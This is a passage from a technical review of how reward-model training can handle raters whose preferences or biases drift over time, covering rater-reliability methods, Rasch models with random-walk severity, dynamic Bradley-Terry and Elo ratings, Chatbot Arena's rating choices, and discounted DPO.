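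Much of the other recent work with a parameter for each rater models how reliable she is, not what she favors. *RE-PO* (2025) alternates between estimating each rater's reliability and retraining the language model with votes weighted by that reliability. On MultiPref, it found a reliable majority and a tail of raters who deserved little weight. Compared with DPO, it raised length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers, from 36.7 to 41.1 for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8 to 31.8 for Mistral-7B. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues, 2026) estimates rewards and raters' competence jointly from comparisons. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) lets reliability depend on the context of the judgment and derives confidence bounds for the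 reward, so a developer can choose the response with the highest lower bound.

These parameters are versions of the sharpness $\alpha_k$ from the previous section, and they offer little protection against a shared bias. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), for example, infers the unknown true preference from the raters' conflicting votes while estimating how far to trust each rater. If all raters came to favor length, their growing agreement would make them look more reliable. If two thirds of them did, the steady third would look unreliable and lose influence, which is wrong under reading A. Ferrara and colleagues found that Group-DRO, which gives more weight to whichever group of raters the model currently fits worst, also offered little protection. It removed at most 18% of the planted biases and did not shorten the answers on MultiPref.

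A richer model gives each rater several parameters. In LoRe, a 2025 method that *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on, all raters share a small set of reward directions, and each rater has her own weight on every direction. If one direction happens to track length, her weight on it has the same role as $\theta_k$, and nobody has to specify the attribute beforehand. But LoRe treats every weight as part of what that person wants, so a developer who trains one chatbot for everybody still has to decide which weights reflect taste and which reflect error.

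### When the bias moves

PEBS has no parameter for length, so it cannot correct the drift in the running example. The pooled reward model scores the longer response 0.57 logits higher, and any positive slope keeps it ahead. Under reading A, the correct gap is 0, which would require a slope of 0 and erase every other difference between responses. Under reading B, the correct gap is 1.2, which would require a slope of 2.1 and more than double every other gap.

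A fixed offset captures a change in severity only as an average. If a rater marks the same responses 4 points lower in each successive batch, her deviations from her starting level are 0, −4, −8 and −12. The fitted offset is −6, which is wrong by 6 points in the first and last batches. Collecting more ratings gives false confidence, because the formula for $V_k$ assumes one true offset with independent noise around it. With 144 ratings, it implies a standard error of about 2 points, although her severity changed by 12.

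Raj checked whether the lines stay accurate over time by fitting them to the earlier 80% of PRISM's ratings and testing them on the rest. The gain was 7.55%, close to the 8.58% from random splits, so differences between raters seem to have lasted while PRISM was collected. This check cannot detect a change that all raters share, because such a change adds about the same error to the single line as to the individual ones. The gain fell to 5.88% when Raj held out whole conversations, so part of the gain from random splits may come from the conversation rather than the rater.

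In BA-DPO, the logit for the longer response in the running example is $g+\theta$, where $g$ is the reward gap and $\theta$ is the bias that all raters share. Both are the same in every batch, so the best fit makes their sum equal the pooled estimate of 0.57. The votes don't determine how that sum is split between $g$ and $\theta$. Ferrara and colleagues initialize both at zero, and in their experiments most of the shared preference ends up in $\theta$. If all of it does in this example, $g$ is 0 and $\theta$ is 0.57.

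That gap is correct under reading A, but the method doesn't detect any drift. It would give the same gap if raters had favored length by a constant 0.57 from the start. Under reading B, the gap is wrong by 1.2. Moving the whole 0.57 into the reward only brings back the pooled fit. To get a gap of 1.2, the developer would have to set the offset to −0.63, and a model with constant offsets gives no reason to choose that value.

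Giving each rater a constant offset can distinguish a change in who is rating from a change in the raters' own biases. Suppose Ann never cares about length and Ben always favors the longer response by 1.2 logits. If Ben casts none of the votes in batch one, 37% in batch two, 71% in batch three and all of them in batch four, the longer response wins as often as in the running example, though neither rater has changed. If Ann and Ben have judged some of the same response pairs, a model with an offset for each rater recovers the 1.2-logit difference between them and fits every batch, which a model with a single shared offset cannot do.

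If the raters themselves change, the estimates are misleading. Suppose Ann's liking rises from 0 to 1.2 over the four batches while Ben's falls from 1.2 to 0. Each rater's offset averages the four values, so the model treats them as identical even though they differ by 1.2 logits at the start and at the end. If Ann drifts in the same way and Ben stays at 0, the model estimates a gap of 0.57 logits between them, but by the last batch the gap is 1.2.

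Individuals can change this much within one sitting. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows people who each labeled 200 images for CIFAR-10H, a public dataset. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved at first, stayed near perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The study selected these people for their pronounced drift, so they do not show how common it is. Image labels also have right answers, while preferences may not. Still, a constant reliability parameter would give too little weight to the first person's early labels and too much to the later ones.

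A constant offset at least produces visible errors. In the running example, it predicts that the longer response wins 63.9% of the time in every batch, which is 14 percentage points too high in the first batch and 13 too low in the last. A developer who kept the timestamps would find the trend by sorting the prediction errors by batch.

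## Offsets that change from session to session

If a constant offset leaves errors that rise from batch to batch, the natural next step is to let the offset change over time. Researchers who study examinations have developed this idea furthest, because examiners may mark essays for days and some grow harsher or more lenient as they go.

Their standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which Katoch and colleagues borrowed to score chatbots. It treats raters as one more "facet" of the measurement, alongside examinees and tasks. For an exam with a single essay question, the formula that Li, Wang and Xie (2020), in *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects*, give for the model reduces to

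$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score } m)}{P(\text{score } m-1)} = e_j - s_k - h_m.$$

Here $e_j$ is the ability of examinee $j$, $s_k$ is the severity of rater $k$, and $h_m$ is the difficulty of moving from score $m-1$ to score $m$. Suppose an examinee has an ability of 1 and the difficulty of moving from a 3 to a 4 is 0. A rater with a severity of 0.5 who is choosing between those two scores gives a 4 with probability 0.62. If her severity rises to 1, the probability for the same essay falls to 0.50.

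Li and colleagues also describe a version in which a rater's severity varies randomly from one examinee to the next. This allows for moods and lapses, but the variations average zero, so the rater's average severity stays the same.

### Three ways to add time

The simplest model of drift adds a shift $u_t$ for each period, such as a day of marking, so that rater $k$'s severity in period $t$ is $s_k+u_t$. All raters share the shift, so it shows whether the panel as a whole became harsher. If Ann becomes 0.6 harsher and Ben 0.6 more lenient, the shift is 0 and the model misses both changes.

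A more flexible model gives every rater a separate severity $s_{k,t}$ in every period. It can represent both Ann and Ben, but it has many parameters and little data for each. With 15 raters and four days, it has 60 severities, each estimated mostly from one rater's marks on one day. It also treats these severities as unrelated, so knowing that Ann was harsh on Monday does not help estimate how harsh she was on Tuesday.

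Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, keeps the separate severities but connects each one to the one before it. The reason is empirical. Earlier studies found that some raters hold steady for the whole marking period and that others tend to change gradually. Uto therefore models severity as a random walk:

$$s_{k,1}\sim N(0,1), \qquad s_{k,t}\sim N(s_{k,t-1},\,w_k^2)\ \text{ for } t>1.$$

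A rater's severity today is her severity yesterday plus a random step, and $w_k$ is the typical size of her steps. Each rater has her own step size, which the model estimates from her marks. A steady rater gets a value near zero. The prior for the step sizes has a median of 0.14, which encodes the belief that most raters move little and a few move a lot. (Uto multiplies the right-hand side of the Rasch formula by 1.7, so one unit of severity in this model is 1.7 logits.)

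The random walk shrinks a rater's estimate toward her own level on neighboring days instead of toward the population mean. Suppose Ann's severity on Monday was 0, and Tuesday's marks alone give an estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.3. If her step size is 0.1, the weight on Tuesday's marks is $0.1^2/(0.1^2+0.3^2)$, or 0.10, and the estimate for Tuesday is 0.05. If her step size is 0.5, the weight is 0.74 and the estimate is 0.37. Wednesday's marks also change Tuesday's estimate, because a high severity on Wednesday makes a high one on Tuesday more likely.

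### What the random walk improves

Uto tested the model on simulated marks, where the true severities are known. The simulations covered 100 to 500 examinees, five or ten raters, and three or five periods. Severity was nearly constant for 60% of the raters and drifted strongly for the rest. The comparison model was identical except that it drew each rater's severity in each period independently. The table gives the root-mean-square error averaged over all the settings, on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of 1.

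| Raters per essay | Severities, random walk | Severities, independent | Abilities, random walk | Abilities, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five or ten | 0.165 | 0.244 | 0.322 | 0.329 |
| Three | 0.247 | 0.336 | 0.467 | 0.480 |
| Two | 0.277 | 0.401 | 0.552 | 0.569 |

The random walk estimates severity more accurately, and its advantage grows as marks become scarcer. In the most demanding setting with full marking (ten raters, five periods and 100 examinees), it cut the error from 0.491 to 0.240. Uto generated the data from the random-walk model, so the gain would probably be smaller for real raters who change in other ways.

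The random walk barely changed the error in the examinees' estimated abilities, which are the stable signal here. An essay's score depends on several raters, whose severity errors partly cancel, and most of the remaining error comes from having few marks per essay. Going from five raters to ten, with every rater marking every essay, reduced the error in abilities from about 0.37 to 0.27, far more than the random walk did.

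Both models in the comparison correct for drift by giving each rater a separate severity in each period, and they differ only in how efficiently they do so. Uto did not fit a model with constant severities, which an examiner who ignored drift would use, so the comparison does not show whether drift matters much for the stable signal.

The size of the prior step matters when marks are scarce. With two or three raters per essay, a prior with a median step of 0.007 flattened real drift, while one with a median step of 1 made steady raters appear to fluctuate. Uto suggests choosing the prior from knowledge of the raters, or fitting the model with several priors and keeping the one with the best predicted accuracy on new data.

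### Linking raters and days

Few exam boards can afford to have every rater mark every essay. A linked design gives each essay to two or three raters whose assignments overlap in a chain, so that raters 1 and 2 share some essays, raters 2 and 3 share others, and so on. This meets the condition that Ferrara and colleagues place on raters who compare responses. In a simulation by Li and colleagues with 500 examinees and ten raters of constant severity, assigning three of the raters to each examinee cut the number of marks to 30% of the full number and raised the average error in the model's parameters from 0.16 to about 0.23.

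When severity drifts, the chain has to connect days as well as raters, just as batches of comparisons need pairs in common. Uto's experiment with real essays did this by giving each rater the essays in a separate random order. If Ann marks an essay on Monday and Ben marks it on Thursday, the essay links her severity on Monday to his on Thursday. With enough such links, the marks determine even a change that all the raters share, leaving only one constant undetermined for the whole exam.

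### Raters who drifted on purpose

For that experiment, 134 Japanese university students each wrote an essay, and ten ordinary raters marked all the essays on a five-point scale over four days. Uto also recruited five raters and told one to become harsher each day, one to become more lenient each day, one to alternate between harsher and more lenient marking, and two to favor certain scores, such as the middle three.

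The model recovered the behavior of the three drifting raters. The estimated severity of the rater Uto had told to become harsher went from −1.19 on the first day to −1.06, 0.08 and 0.32 on later days, and that of the rater told to become more lenient fell from 0.73 to −0.03. Most of the ordinary raters hardly changed, but one had an estimated step size of 0.37, larger than the 0.33 estimated for the rater told to become more lenient. Drift of that size can therefore occur without instruction, as it did in one rater out of ten.

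Uto compared models by WAIC, which estimates how well a model will predict new data (lower is better). The random walk improved WAIC from 4,686.8 to 4,662.4 for all 15 raters. Giving each rater her own thresholds between scores improved it by about 265, more than ten times as much, so these raters differed more in how they used the scale than the random walk could capture. Again, every model let severity vary by day.

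By a rough calculation from these estimates, a model that ignored drift would assign the rater who became harsher a constant severity of about −0.46, which is wrong by 0.73 on the first day and 0.78 on the last. If she were one of only two raters, an essay she marked on the first day would gain about 0.4 standard deviations of ability, and one she marked on the last day would lose about as much.

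### Effects of order within a session

A rater's severity toward an examinee can also depend on the ability of the previous one. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) represents this with a coefficient for each rater. A rater with a coefficient of 0.5 is on average 0.5 units harsher toward whoever follows an examinee one unit above the mean, while a negative coefficient would make her more lenient. The model also lets raters' sharpness change smoothly over the session.

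Unlike Uto, they measured how much ignoring these effects worsens ability estimates. They simulated 30 examinees, each scored on 30 items by three raters from a pool of five, and gave three of the five strong reactions to the previous examinee. Their dynamic model estimated abilities with an error of 0.751, against 0.885 for the same model without order effects. When abilities fell into two clusters, the errors were 0.840 and 1.033. Abilities in these simulations had a standard deviation of about 2.4. When the raters had no such reactions, the dynamic model did slightly worse than the simpler one, with errors of 0.744 and 0.709 for a single cluster.

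The evidence from real raters is weaker. Mignemi and colleagues analyzed 100 volunteers who each rated ten odors on scales such as pleasantness. Sharpness started 14% below its average, peaked at about 10% above it near the ninth odor, then dipped slightly, which looks like practice followed by some fatigue. A few people had large estimated reactions to the previous odor, but these estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero. In a second dataset, from a clinical exam of dental students, every such estimate was compatible with zero, though the researchers had to assume that the data file listed the marks in the order they were given.

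Changes in sharpness also affect comparisons. If the longer response leads by 1.2 logits, the changes in the odor study would raise its share of wins from 73.7% at the start of a session to 78.9% at the peak. That increase is far too small to explain the rise from 50% to 76.9% in the running example, but it is large enough to matter if a company always puts one kind of prompt at the start of a session. Mignemi and colleagues estimate one curve for all raters, so their model would miss a person who tires while others improve. A smooth curve also suits gradual changes better than sudden ones.

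### Tracking accuracy as it changes

When a task has right answers, the natural quantity to track is accuracy. *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) does this with a particle filter, which holds a set of weighted guesses about each labeler's current accuracy. When a new label arrives, the guesses that made it more probable gain weight, and the weighted average becomes the new estimate. Between labels, the guesses spread out a little because the labeler's accuracy may have changed. The method uses the estimates to decide whom to ask next. It produced better labels than a majority vote of all labelers, with fewer queries, and it tracked the labelers' true accuracy quite well without expert answers to check against.

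Such a filter updates its estimate after each label, so a company could use it during data collection. Uto's method fits all the periods together after the marks are collected, which lets later marks correct earlier estimates.

Without expert answers, however, a tracker can judge a labeler only by her agreement with others, and Jung and Lease (2015) point out in *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision* that this cannot expose a shared bias. In a study of 49 crowd workers who judged whether web pages were relevant to a search, they examined how best to use a small number of expert answers. With fewer than 25 expert answers per worker, saving some for periodic checks tended to predict a worker's later accuracy better than using them all at the start. Similarly, a developer who checks raters only in the first week might learn that they began without a length bias, but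 can't tell from those checks whether a later change is drift.

### A random walk for comparisons

Because severity cancels when a rater chooses between two responses, a random walk on severity would have no effect on a reward model. It has to go on something that survives the choice, such as attribute bias. The following model is a construction that puts Uto's random walk on Ferrara and colleagues' bias term, and neither paper fits it:

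$$\begin{aligned}P_{k,t}(y \succ y') &= \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')+\theta_{k,t}\,(a(y)-a(y'))\big),\\ \theta_{k,t} &= m_t+\varepsilon_{k,t},\\ m_t&\sim N(m_{t-1},\,w^2), \qquad \varepsilon_{k,t}\sim N(\varepsilon_{k,t-1},\,w_k^2).\end{aligned}$$

The reward $r$ does not change over time, so it represents the stable preference signal. In batch $t$, $m_t$ is the liking for length that all raters share, and $\varepsilon_{k,t}$ is rater $k$'s departure from it. Both follow random walks. Fitting the model requires a rater identity and a date for every vote, as well as repeated or similar pairs that link the batches.

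Estimating the shared liking for length separately matters because each rater supplies little data. If a rater casts 20 votes per batch on pairs that differ in length, the estimate of her log odds of choosing the longer response in one batch has a standard error of about 0.45 logits. That is more than the 0.4 logits by which the liking grows in each batch of the running example. Pooling all 1,000 votes in a batch reduces the standard error to about 0.06.

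The step size then determines how much of the change appears in the estimates. Uto's median step of 0.14 corresponds to 0.23 logits. If a developer fixed the step at that value and fitted the 20-vote rater alone, her estimated liking would rise by less than a third of the true 1.2 logits, because most of the trend would be treated as chance. A shared walk with the same step, fitted to 1,000 votes per batch, would recover more than nine tenths of the rise. A developer would normally estimate the step from the data, but 20 votes are too few to estimate it well.

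### Where the walk starts

In the running example, the votes determine the sum of the reward gap $g$ and the shared liking $m_t$ in each batch. With plenty of votes, the model has to satisfy

$$g+m_1=0,\quad g+m_2=0.4,\quad g+m_3=0.8,\quad g+m_4=1.2.$$

There are four equations and five unknowns. The random walk does not provide a fifth equation, because it depends only on the steps from one batch to the next. Every step is 0.4 whether the liking rises from 0 to 1.2 or from −1.2 to 0, so both paths are equally probable under the random walk.

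Exam researchers solve the same problem by convention. Li and colleagues require the raters' severities to average zero, and Mignemi and colleagues use a mixture of sum-to-zero constraints and priors centered at zero. This is harmless in an exam because raising every severity and every ability by 0.5 changes no probability and leaves the examinees in the same order.

The same convention causes errors when the offset is a preference for longer responses. Adding the four equations gives $4g+(m_1+m_2+m_3+m_4)=2.4$. If the offsets must sum to zero, then $g=0.6$, the same gap that a penalty on squared biases gives. This is wrong by 0.6 under both readings. The constant matters here because it changes the scores of long responses but not those of short ones.

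The result is almost the same as the 0.57 from the fit that ignored dates, but the error is harder to find. Unlike a constant offset, changing offsets reproduce all four shares of wins exactly, so a developer who checked only prediction errors would have no reason to doubt the gap.

Uto's convention, which centers the prior for each rater's first severity at zero, would give a different answer. Here it would center $m_1$ at zero. Since the raters in the first batch are indifferent to length, the fit would be $m_1=0$ and $g=0$, which is correct under reading A. Centering $m_1$ at zero amounts to assuming that the raters had no shared bias when they started. If the batches had arrived in the opposite order, with the liking for length falling from 1.2 to 0, the same assumption would give a gap of 1.2.

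Another reason exam researchers can treat every change as error is that an essay stays the same from one day to the next. If the same rater would give it a lower mark on Thursday than on Monday, the change must be in her. But people who use a chatbot can come to want something different, and the model above would count that change as bias too.

A developer who believes reading B can still use the model without settling the constant. The votes in the last batch directly determine the sum $g+m_4$, so it is 1.2 under either convention. Adding the last offset back to the reward, as $r(y)+m_4\,a(y)$, therefore gives the current preference. The votes in the first batch likewise determine that $g+m_1=0$. Finding $g$ alone requires an outside assumption, yet $g$ is the value that a method such as BA-DPO keeps when it discards the offsets after training.

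## Bradley-Terry models with scores that change over time

Exam researchers assume that an essay stays the same while the rater changes. Sports statisticians assume the reverse. The rules for deciding who won are the same all season, so if a team wins more often in spring than in autumn, the statistician concludes that the team has improved. Their model has no parameters for raters, and every item has a score that depends on the date:

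$$P_t(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r_t(y)-r_t(y')\big).$$

Unlike a team, a response stays the same over time because its text is fixed. If $r_t(y)$ rises between week one and week six, the change must be in the people who judge the response. The model still includes that change in the response's score, which suits a developer who wants to know current preferences.

Periods are often too short to estimate $r_t$ by fitting a separate Bradley-Terry model to each one. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (Bong, Li and colleagues, 2020) analyzes American football data in which a round consists of 16 games among 32 teams. Each team plays only one opponent per round, so a single round cannot rank the league. The methods below therefore also use comparisons from other periods, assuming that scores change gradually.

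### Updating the last score

The Elo rating system, familiar from chess, keeps only the latest scores and corrects them after each game. Written for the gap $g$ between two responses, the rule is

$$g_{\text{new}} = g + k\,\big(s-\sigma(g)\big),$$

where $s$ is 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. If the current gap gives the longer response a 60% chance, a win raises the gap by $0.4k$ and a loss lowers it by $0.6k$. The rule never discards an old vote, but every later correction reduces its influence.

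The step size $k$ determines how fast that happens. Suppose a developer applies the rule to the running example, with 1,000 votes per batch and a starting gap of 0. By the end of the fourth batch, the raters' actual liking is 1.2. With $k=0.001$, the estimated gap reaches only about 0.42 by then. With $k=0.01$, it reaches about 1.13, with random fluctuations of about 0.07. With $k=0.1$, it averages about 1.2, but the fluctuations grow to 0.22.

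In a state-space model, assumptions about how scores change determine the size of the correction. The usual assumption is the random walk that Uto uses for severity, $r_t(y) = r_{t-1}(y) + \text{a random step}$. A Bayesian update combines the previous score with the new results, and the correction is larger when the previous score is uncertain or the typical step is large. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2023) trace this line of work in *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*. Fahrmeir and Tutz first applied a state-space version of the Bradley-Terry model to sports results in 1994, and Glickman's Glicko rating system uses the same kind of Bayesian update.

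Few theoretical guarantees exist for such models. Karlé and Tyagi (2023), in *Dynamic Ranking with the BTL Model* (BTL stands for Bradley-Terry-Luce), describe a result by Li and Wakin that when scores change by random steps, the error in the latest scores falls as the number of measurements per period grows. But the measurements in Li and Wakin's model are margins, such as goal differences, which carry more information than a vote for one side.

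### Weighting nearby comparisons

Bong and colleagues make no assumption about how the steps arise. To estimate the scores at date $t$, they fit the ordinary Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons and give more weight to those made near $t$:

$$\hat r_t = \arg\min_{r}\; -\sum_{i} W_h(t_i-t)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y_i^+)-r(y_i^-)\big).$$

The weight $W_h$ is a kernel, such as a bell curve centered on $t$, and its width $h$ is called the bandwidth. A different $t$ gives different weights and so different scores. Because the bell curve never reaches zero, Ford's condition that a chain of wins leads from each item to every other has to hold only for all rounds combined, not within each round.

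The method assumes that the probability of one team beating another changes no faster than some fixed rate (Lipschitz continuity), so this probability may change direction sharply but may not jump. If the teams also play one another about equally often, the largest error in any team's score goes to zero as the numbers of teams and games grow. If the Bradley-Terry model is false, the estimates still approach the scores that best approximate the real win probabilities.

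Bong and colleagues simulated 50 teams whose scores changed smoothly over 50 dates, with one game between every pair at each date. Their method's rankings were off by 2.29 places on average, compared with 3.75 for separate Bradley-Terry fits at each date. In a second simulation, where results did not follow the Bradley-Terry model, their method was off by 5.48 places and the separate fits by 10.70. The gain in predicting individual games was much smaller. Average loss on held-out games fell from 0.56 to 0.55 in the first simulation and from 0.71 to 0.68 in the second.

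### A random walk among the items

Another estimator replaces the optimization with a Markov chain, a process that here moves at random between items. From item $i$, the chain picks one of the $n$ items, $j$, at random and moves there with probability equal to the share of comparisons between $i$ and $j$ that $j$ won. Otherwise it stays at $i$. The chain tends to spend more time at items that win often, and if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the long-run share of time it spends at item $y$ is proportional to $e^{r(y)}$.

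In the fourth batch of the running example, the walker moves from the shorter response to the longer one with probability 0.769/2 and back with probability 0.231/2, so in the long run it spends 76.9% of its time at the longer response. The log of the ratio of time spent at the longer response to time spent at the shorter one is ln(0.769/0.231), or about 1.2, which is the gap between their Bradley-Terry scores.

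This method, Rank Centrality, was designed for fixed scores. To track changing scores, Karlé and Tyagi compute win shares from comparisons in a window around the date of interest, weighting them equally. Tian and colleagues use every comparison and weight it with a kernel. Both methods need only linear algebra, and Tian and colleagues' method can compute exact score updates when new comparisons arrive. With 100 items and 150 rounds, Karlé and Tyagi's method took 13 seconds and the kernel-weighted likelihood took 66 seconds. Their errors on simulated data were similar.

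Karlé and Tyagi make the same Lipschitz assumption as Bong and colleagues. They prove that over $T$ rounds, with a window of order $T^{2/3}$, the error shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/3}$. One comparison per pair in a round is enough, and the comparisons in a single round don't have to link all the items as long as those in the whole window do. In a simulation with 100 rounds, the error was smallest close to the predicted window of about 22 rounds on either side.

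Tian and colleagues assume smoother scores, without sharp turns, so their error shrinks faster as the data grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, 1,000 times as much data cuts the error about 32-fold if scores never change, 16-fold if they follow a smooth curve, and 10-fold if they can turn sharply. Tian and colleagues also derive the distribution of their estimates, which gives confidence intervals. For the end of the 2017–18 basketball season, they estimate that the Golden State Warriors had a 0.51 chance of beating the Houston Rockets, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.57. Because the interval includes 0.5, it is unclear from the data which team was better.

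Results on real data are mixed when there are few comparisons. Karlé and Tyagi compared their estimates of team strength for five football seasons with published Elo ratings. Their estimates had correlations of 0.28 to 0.52 with Elo, while those from the kernel-weighted likelihood had correlations of −0.34 to 0.09. But both methods' team rankings agreed with Elo's little better than chance, with rank correlations between −0.20 and 0.25. Each team plays only 16 games a season, and the Elo ratings are also estimates.

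### How wide the window should be

A wide window blurs change because it averages over votes from periods when the scores were different. A narrow window contains few votes, so chance affects the estimate more. The table shows results for the running example with a bell-curve kernel. The middle columns give the gap the method would find with unlimited votes. The last two columns give the approximate typical error in the fourth batch, from blur and chance together, for two amounts of data.

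| Bandwidth | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Error, 20 votes per batch | Error, 1,000 votes per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each batch alone | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 batches | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 1 batch | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 3 batches | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

With 20 votes per batch, a bandwidth of one batch gives the smallest error, even though it underestimates the latest gap by 0.22. With 1,000 votes, any smoothing makes the estimate worse. With a bandwidth of three batches, the scores barely change between batches and approach the pooled estimate of 0.57.

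Blur is worst in the first and last batches. In the second batch, votes from before and after pull the estimate in opposite directions, so most of the blur cancels. The last batch has only earlier neighbors, so its estimate lags. Tian and colleagues' error bound therefore covers only times inside the period, not its ends. But a developer who wants the current preference needs the estimate at the end.

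Basketball shows the same trade-off. Tian and colleagues predicted the winner of every game in three NBA seasons from earlier games:

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Rank Centrality with fixed scores | 59.3% |
| Kernel, bandwidth 0.1 seasons | 63.0% |
| Kernel, bandwidth 0.5 seasons | 63.4% |
| Kernel, bandwidth 1 season | 63.8% |
| Kernel, bandwidth 1.5 seasons | 61.7% |
| Elo | 63.6% |

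Letting scores change over time helped by more than four percentage points. The best kernel's advantage over Elo is about ten games out of 3,690, too few to favor either method. This version of Elo also uses the margin of victory.

Bong and colleagues predict each comparison from all the others and choose the bandwidth with the lowest average loss. Most comparisons have neighbors both before and after them, so this test understates the lag at the end of the data. Predicting later votes from earlier ones, as in the basketball test, is a better match for a reward model whose users arrive after the data is collected. Both tests measure how well the scores predict raters' votes, so under reading A of the running example they would favor a bandwidth that tracks the drift closely.

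### Sudden changes

A smooth curve poorly describes the sudden change when a company replaces its vendor or rewrites its instructions. Li, Rinaldo and Wang's model holds scores constant between abrupt changes and estimates when the changes occurred. In the later *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition*, Lu, Shi and Tian (2025) let scores vary continuously and look for dates when items change groups, where a group is a set of items whose scores stay similar between those dates.

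Within a given interval, their method starts from the kernel estimates and adds a penalty on the difference between neighboring items' score paths. The penalty merges items whose paths are close, and the method then re-estimates one path per group from the pooled comparisons. To date the changes, it splits the record at candidate dates that the analyst supplies and chooses the split with the best fit after a penalty for each group and each phase.

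Pooling helps when data are scarce. In one simulation with 20 items, it cut the mean squared error of the scores from 0.121 for the kernel method to 0.036. In a simulation of changing groups, the method found the right number of changes in 97.4% of runs, while a simpler rule that grouped each interval separately always found too many. In a harder setting with few comparisons, the method found the right number in 80.4% of runs. On NBA games from 2014 to 2019, it found two changes, at the trade deadline of the 2015–16 season and at the end of the 2016–17 season. It considered only trade deadlines and breaks between seasons as possible times for a change.

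A company that collects preference data can also supply candidate dates, such as the day it changed vendors. If long and short responses belonged to one group before that day and to two groups after it, the timing would suggest that the vendor change caused the split.

### Why Chatbot Arena chose fixed scores

The research organization LMSYS launched the chatbot ranking site Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, in May 2023 with Elo ratings, which allow scores to change over time. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update of December 2023 explains why the site switched to a single Bradley-Terry fit over all the votes, by then more than 130,000.

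Elo suits chess because players improve and because federations around the world can update ratings without a central record. LMSYS had the complete record, and most of the chatbots were fixed models that could not improve. Giving recent votes more weight therefore brought no benefit and made the ratings unstable. To deal with this, LMSYS at first shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders and averaged the resulting ratings, which removed the dependence on order that distinguishes Elo. The averaged ratings were nearly the same as those from the Bradley-Terry fit, but their confidence intervals were too wide.

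A chatbot's score can change even if the chatbot doesn't, because votes also depend on who votes and what they ask. LMSYS had to consider this when it separated two versions of GPT-4 that it had been pooling. The March 2023 version had a rating of 1201 and the June version 1152, a difference of 0.28 logits, or an expected win rate of 57% for the older version. The site had replaced the older version with the newer one on June 27, so the two had never competed. LMSYS offered three possible explanations: the voters or their prompts had changed around July, the older version had never faced the newer chatbots, or people really preferred it. LMSYS put the older version back online to test these explanations, and its win rates held up after about 1,000 new votes.

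LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published when the site released 140,000 conversations in July 2025, plotted chatbot ratings by date, with Mixtral fixed at 1114 as the reference point. LMArena traced much of the movement in ratings to a new interface on its website, launched on May 27. The interface let users continue a conversation after voting, with a new pair of chatbots that received the previous winner's answer as context. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds. Including them lowered the rating of every Gemini model and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

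A dynamic Bradley-Terry model would put such an effect into the chatbots' scores, even if neither the chatbots nor the voters' tastes had changed. LMArena also reported that the weights measuring how much style affects votes were fairly stable over time. This is the release's closest check on the kind of drift in the running example, and it showed little drift in these data. But the voters were members of the public who chose to use the site, so the result may not hold for paid raters who compare responses all day.

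### From teams to responses

In Bong and colleagues' simulation, every team plays 49 games at each of 50 dates. A typical response is compared only once, so there is no path to estimate for it. Features do recur, however. Every batch contains longer and shorter responses, so a developer can let the weight on a feature change and keep the rest of the score fixed:

$$r_t(y) = r(y) + w_t\,a(y).$$

Here $a(y)$ again marks long responses, and $w_t$ is the value of length at date $t$. The model therefore gives a response from the first batch a score for the fourth batch, even though nobody compared it again. LMArena's style weights, estimated for chatbots, are an example of $w_t$.

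The kernel also works without a named feature. A developer can train a reward model on all the comparisons, weighted by how close they are to date $t$, and the network will learn which features mattered around then. At the latest date, this means weighting recent comparisons more heavily, which developers have also done when training language models. Estimating the whole path would require training one network per date. It would take less compute to train the network once and, for each date, refit only the last layer, which combines the network's features into a score.

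Sharing strength through features has two drawbacks. A network has many more weights than the single one in the running example, so each batch provides less information about each weight, and the developer needs a wider window, which adds blur. The features must also mean the same thing in every batch, or output shift will show up as a change in $w_t$.

The running example has no output shift, and with 1,000 votes per batch and no smoothing, the method's estimates are close to the true gaps of 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. This model and the random walk on bias from the previous section assign the same probability to every vote, because $r(y)+w_t\,a(y)$ and $r(y)+m_t\,a(y)$ are the same expression. They differ only in whether the developer discards the part that changes over time as bias or keeps it as part of the reward.

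Under reading B, keeping it is right, and the latest gap of 1.2 is the right one to use. Under reading A, that gap is wrong by 1.2, about twice the error of the pooled fit, which ignored dates. Under both readings, the dynamic model would still predict the next week's votes better than the pooled fit, as long as the raters kept judging as they did in the fourth batch.

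## Weighting recent comparisons more heavily

A developer who only wants to know what people prefer today can train one model and give older votes less weight. Son and colleagues added this idea to DPO in 2024 and called the result non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), where "non-stationary" means changing over time. It resembles kernel smoothing at the latest date, except that a vote's weight shrinks by a constant factor for each period since it was cast.

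### The discounted loss

Call the present period $T$, so that the votes come from periods 1 to $T-1$, and let $t_i$ be the period of comparison $i$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

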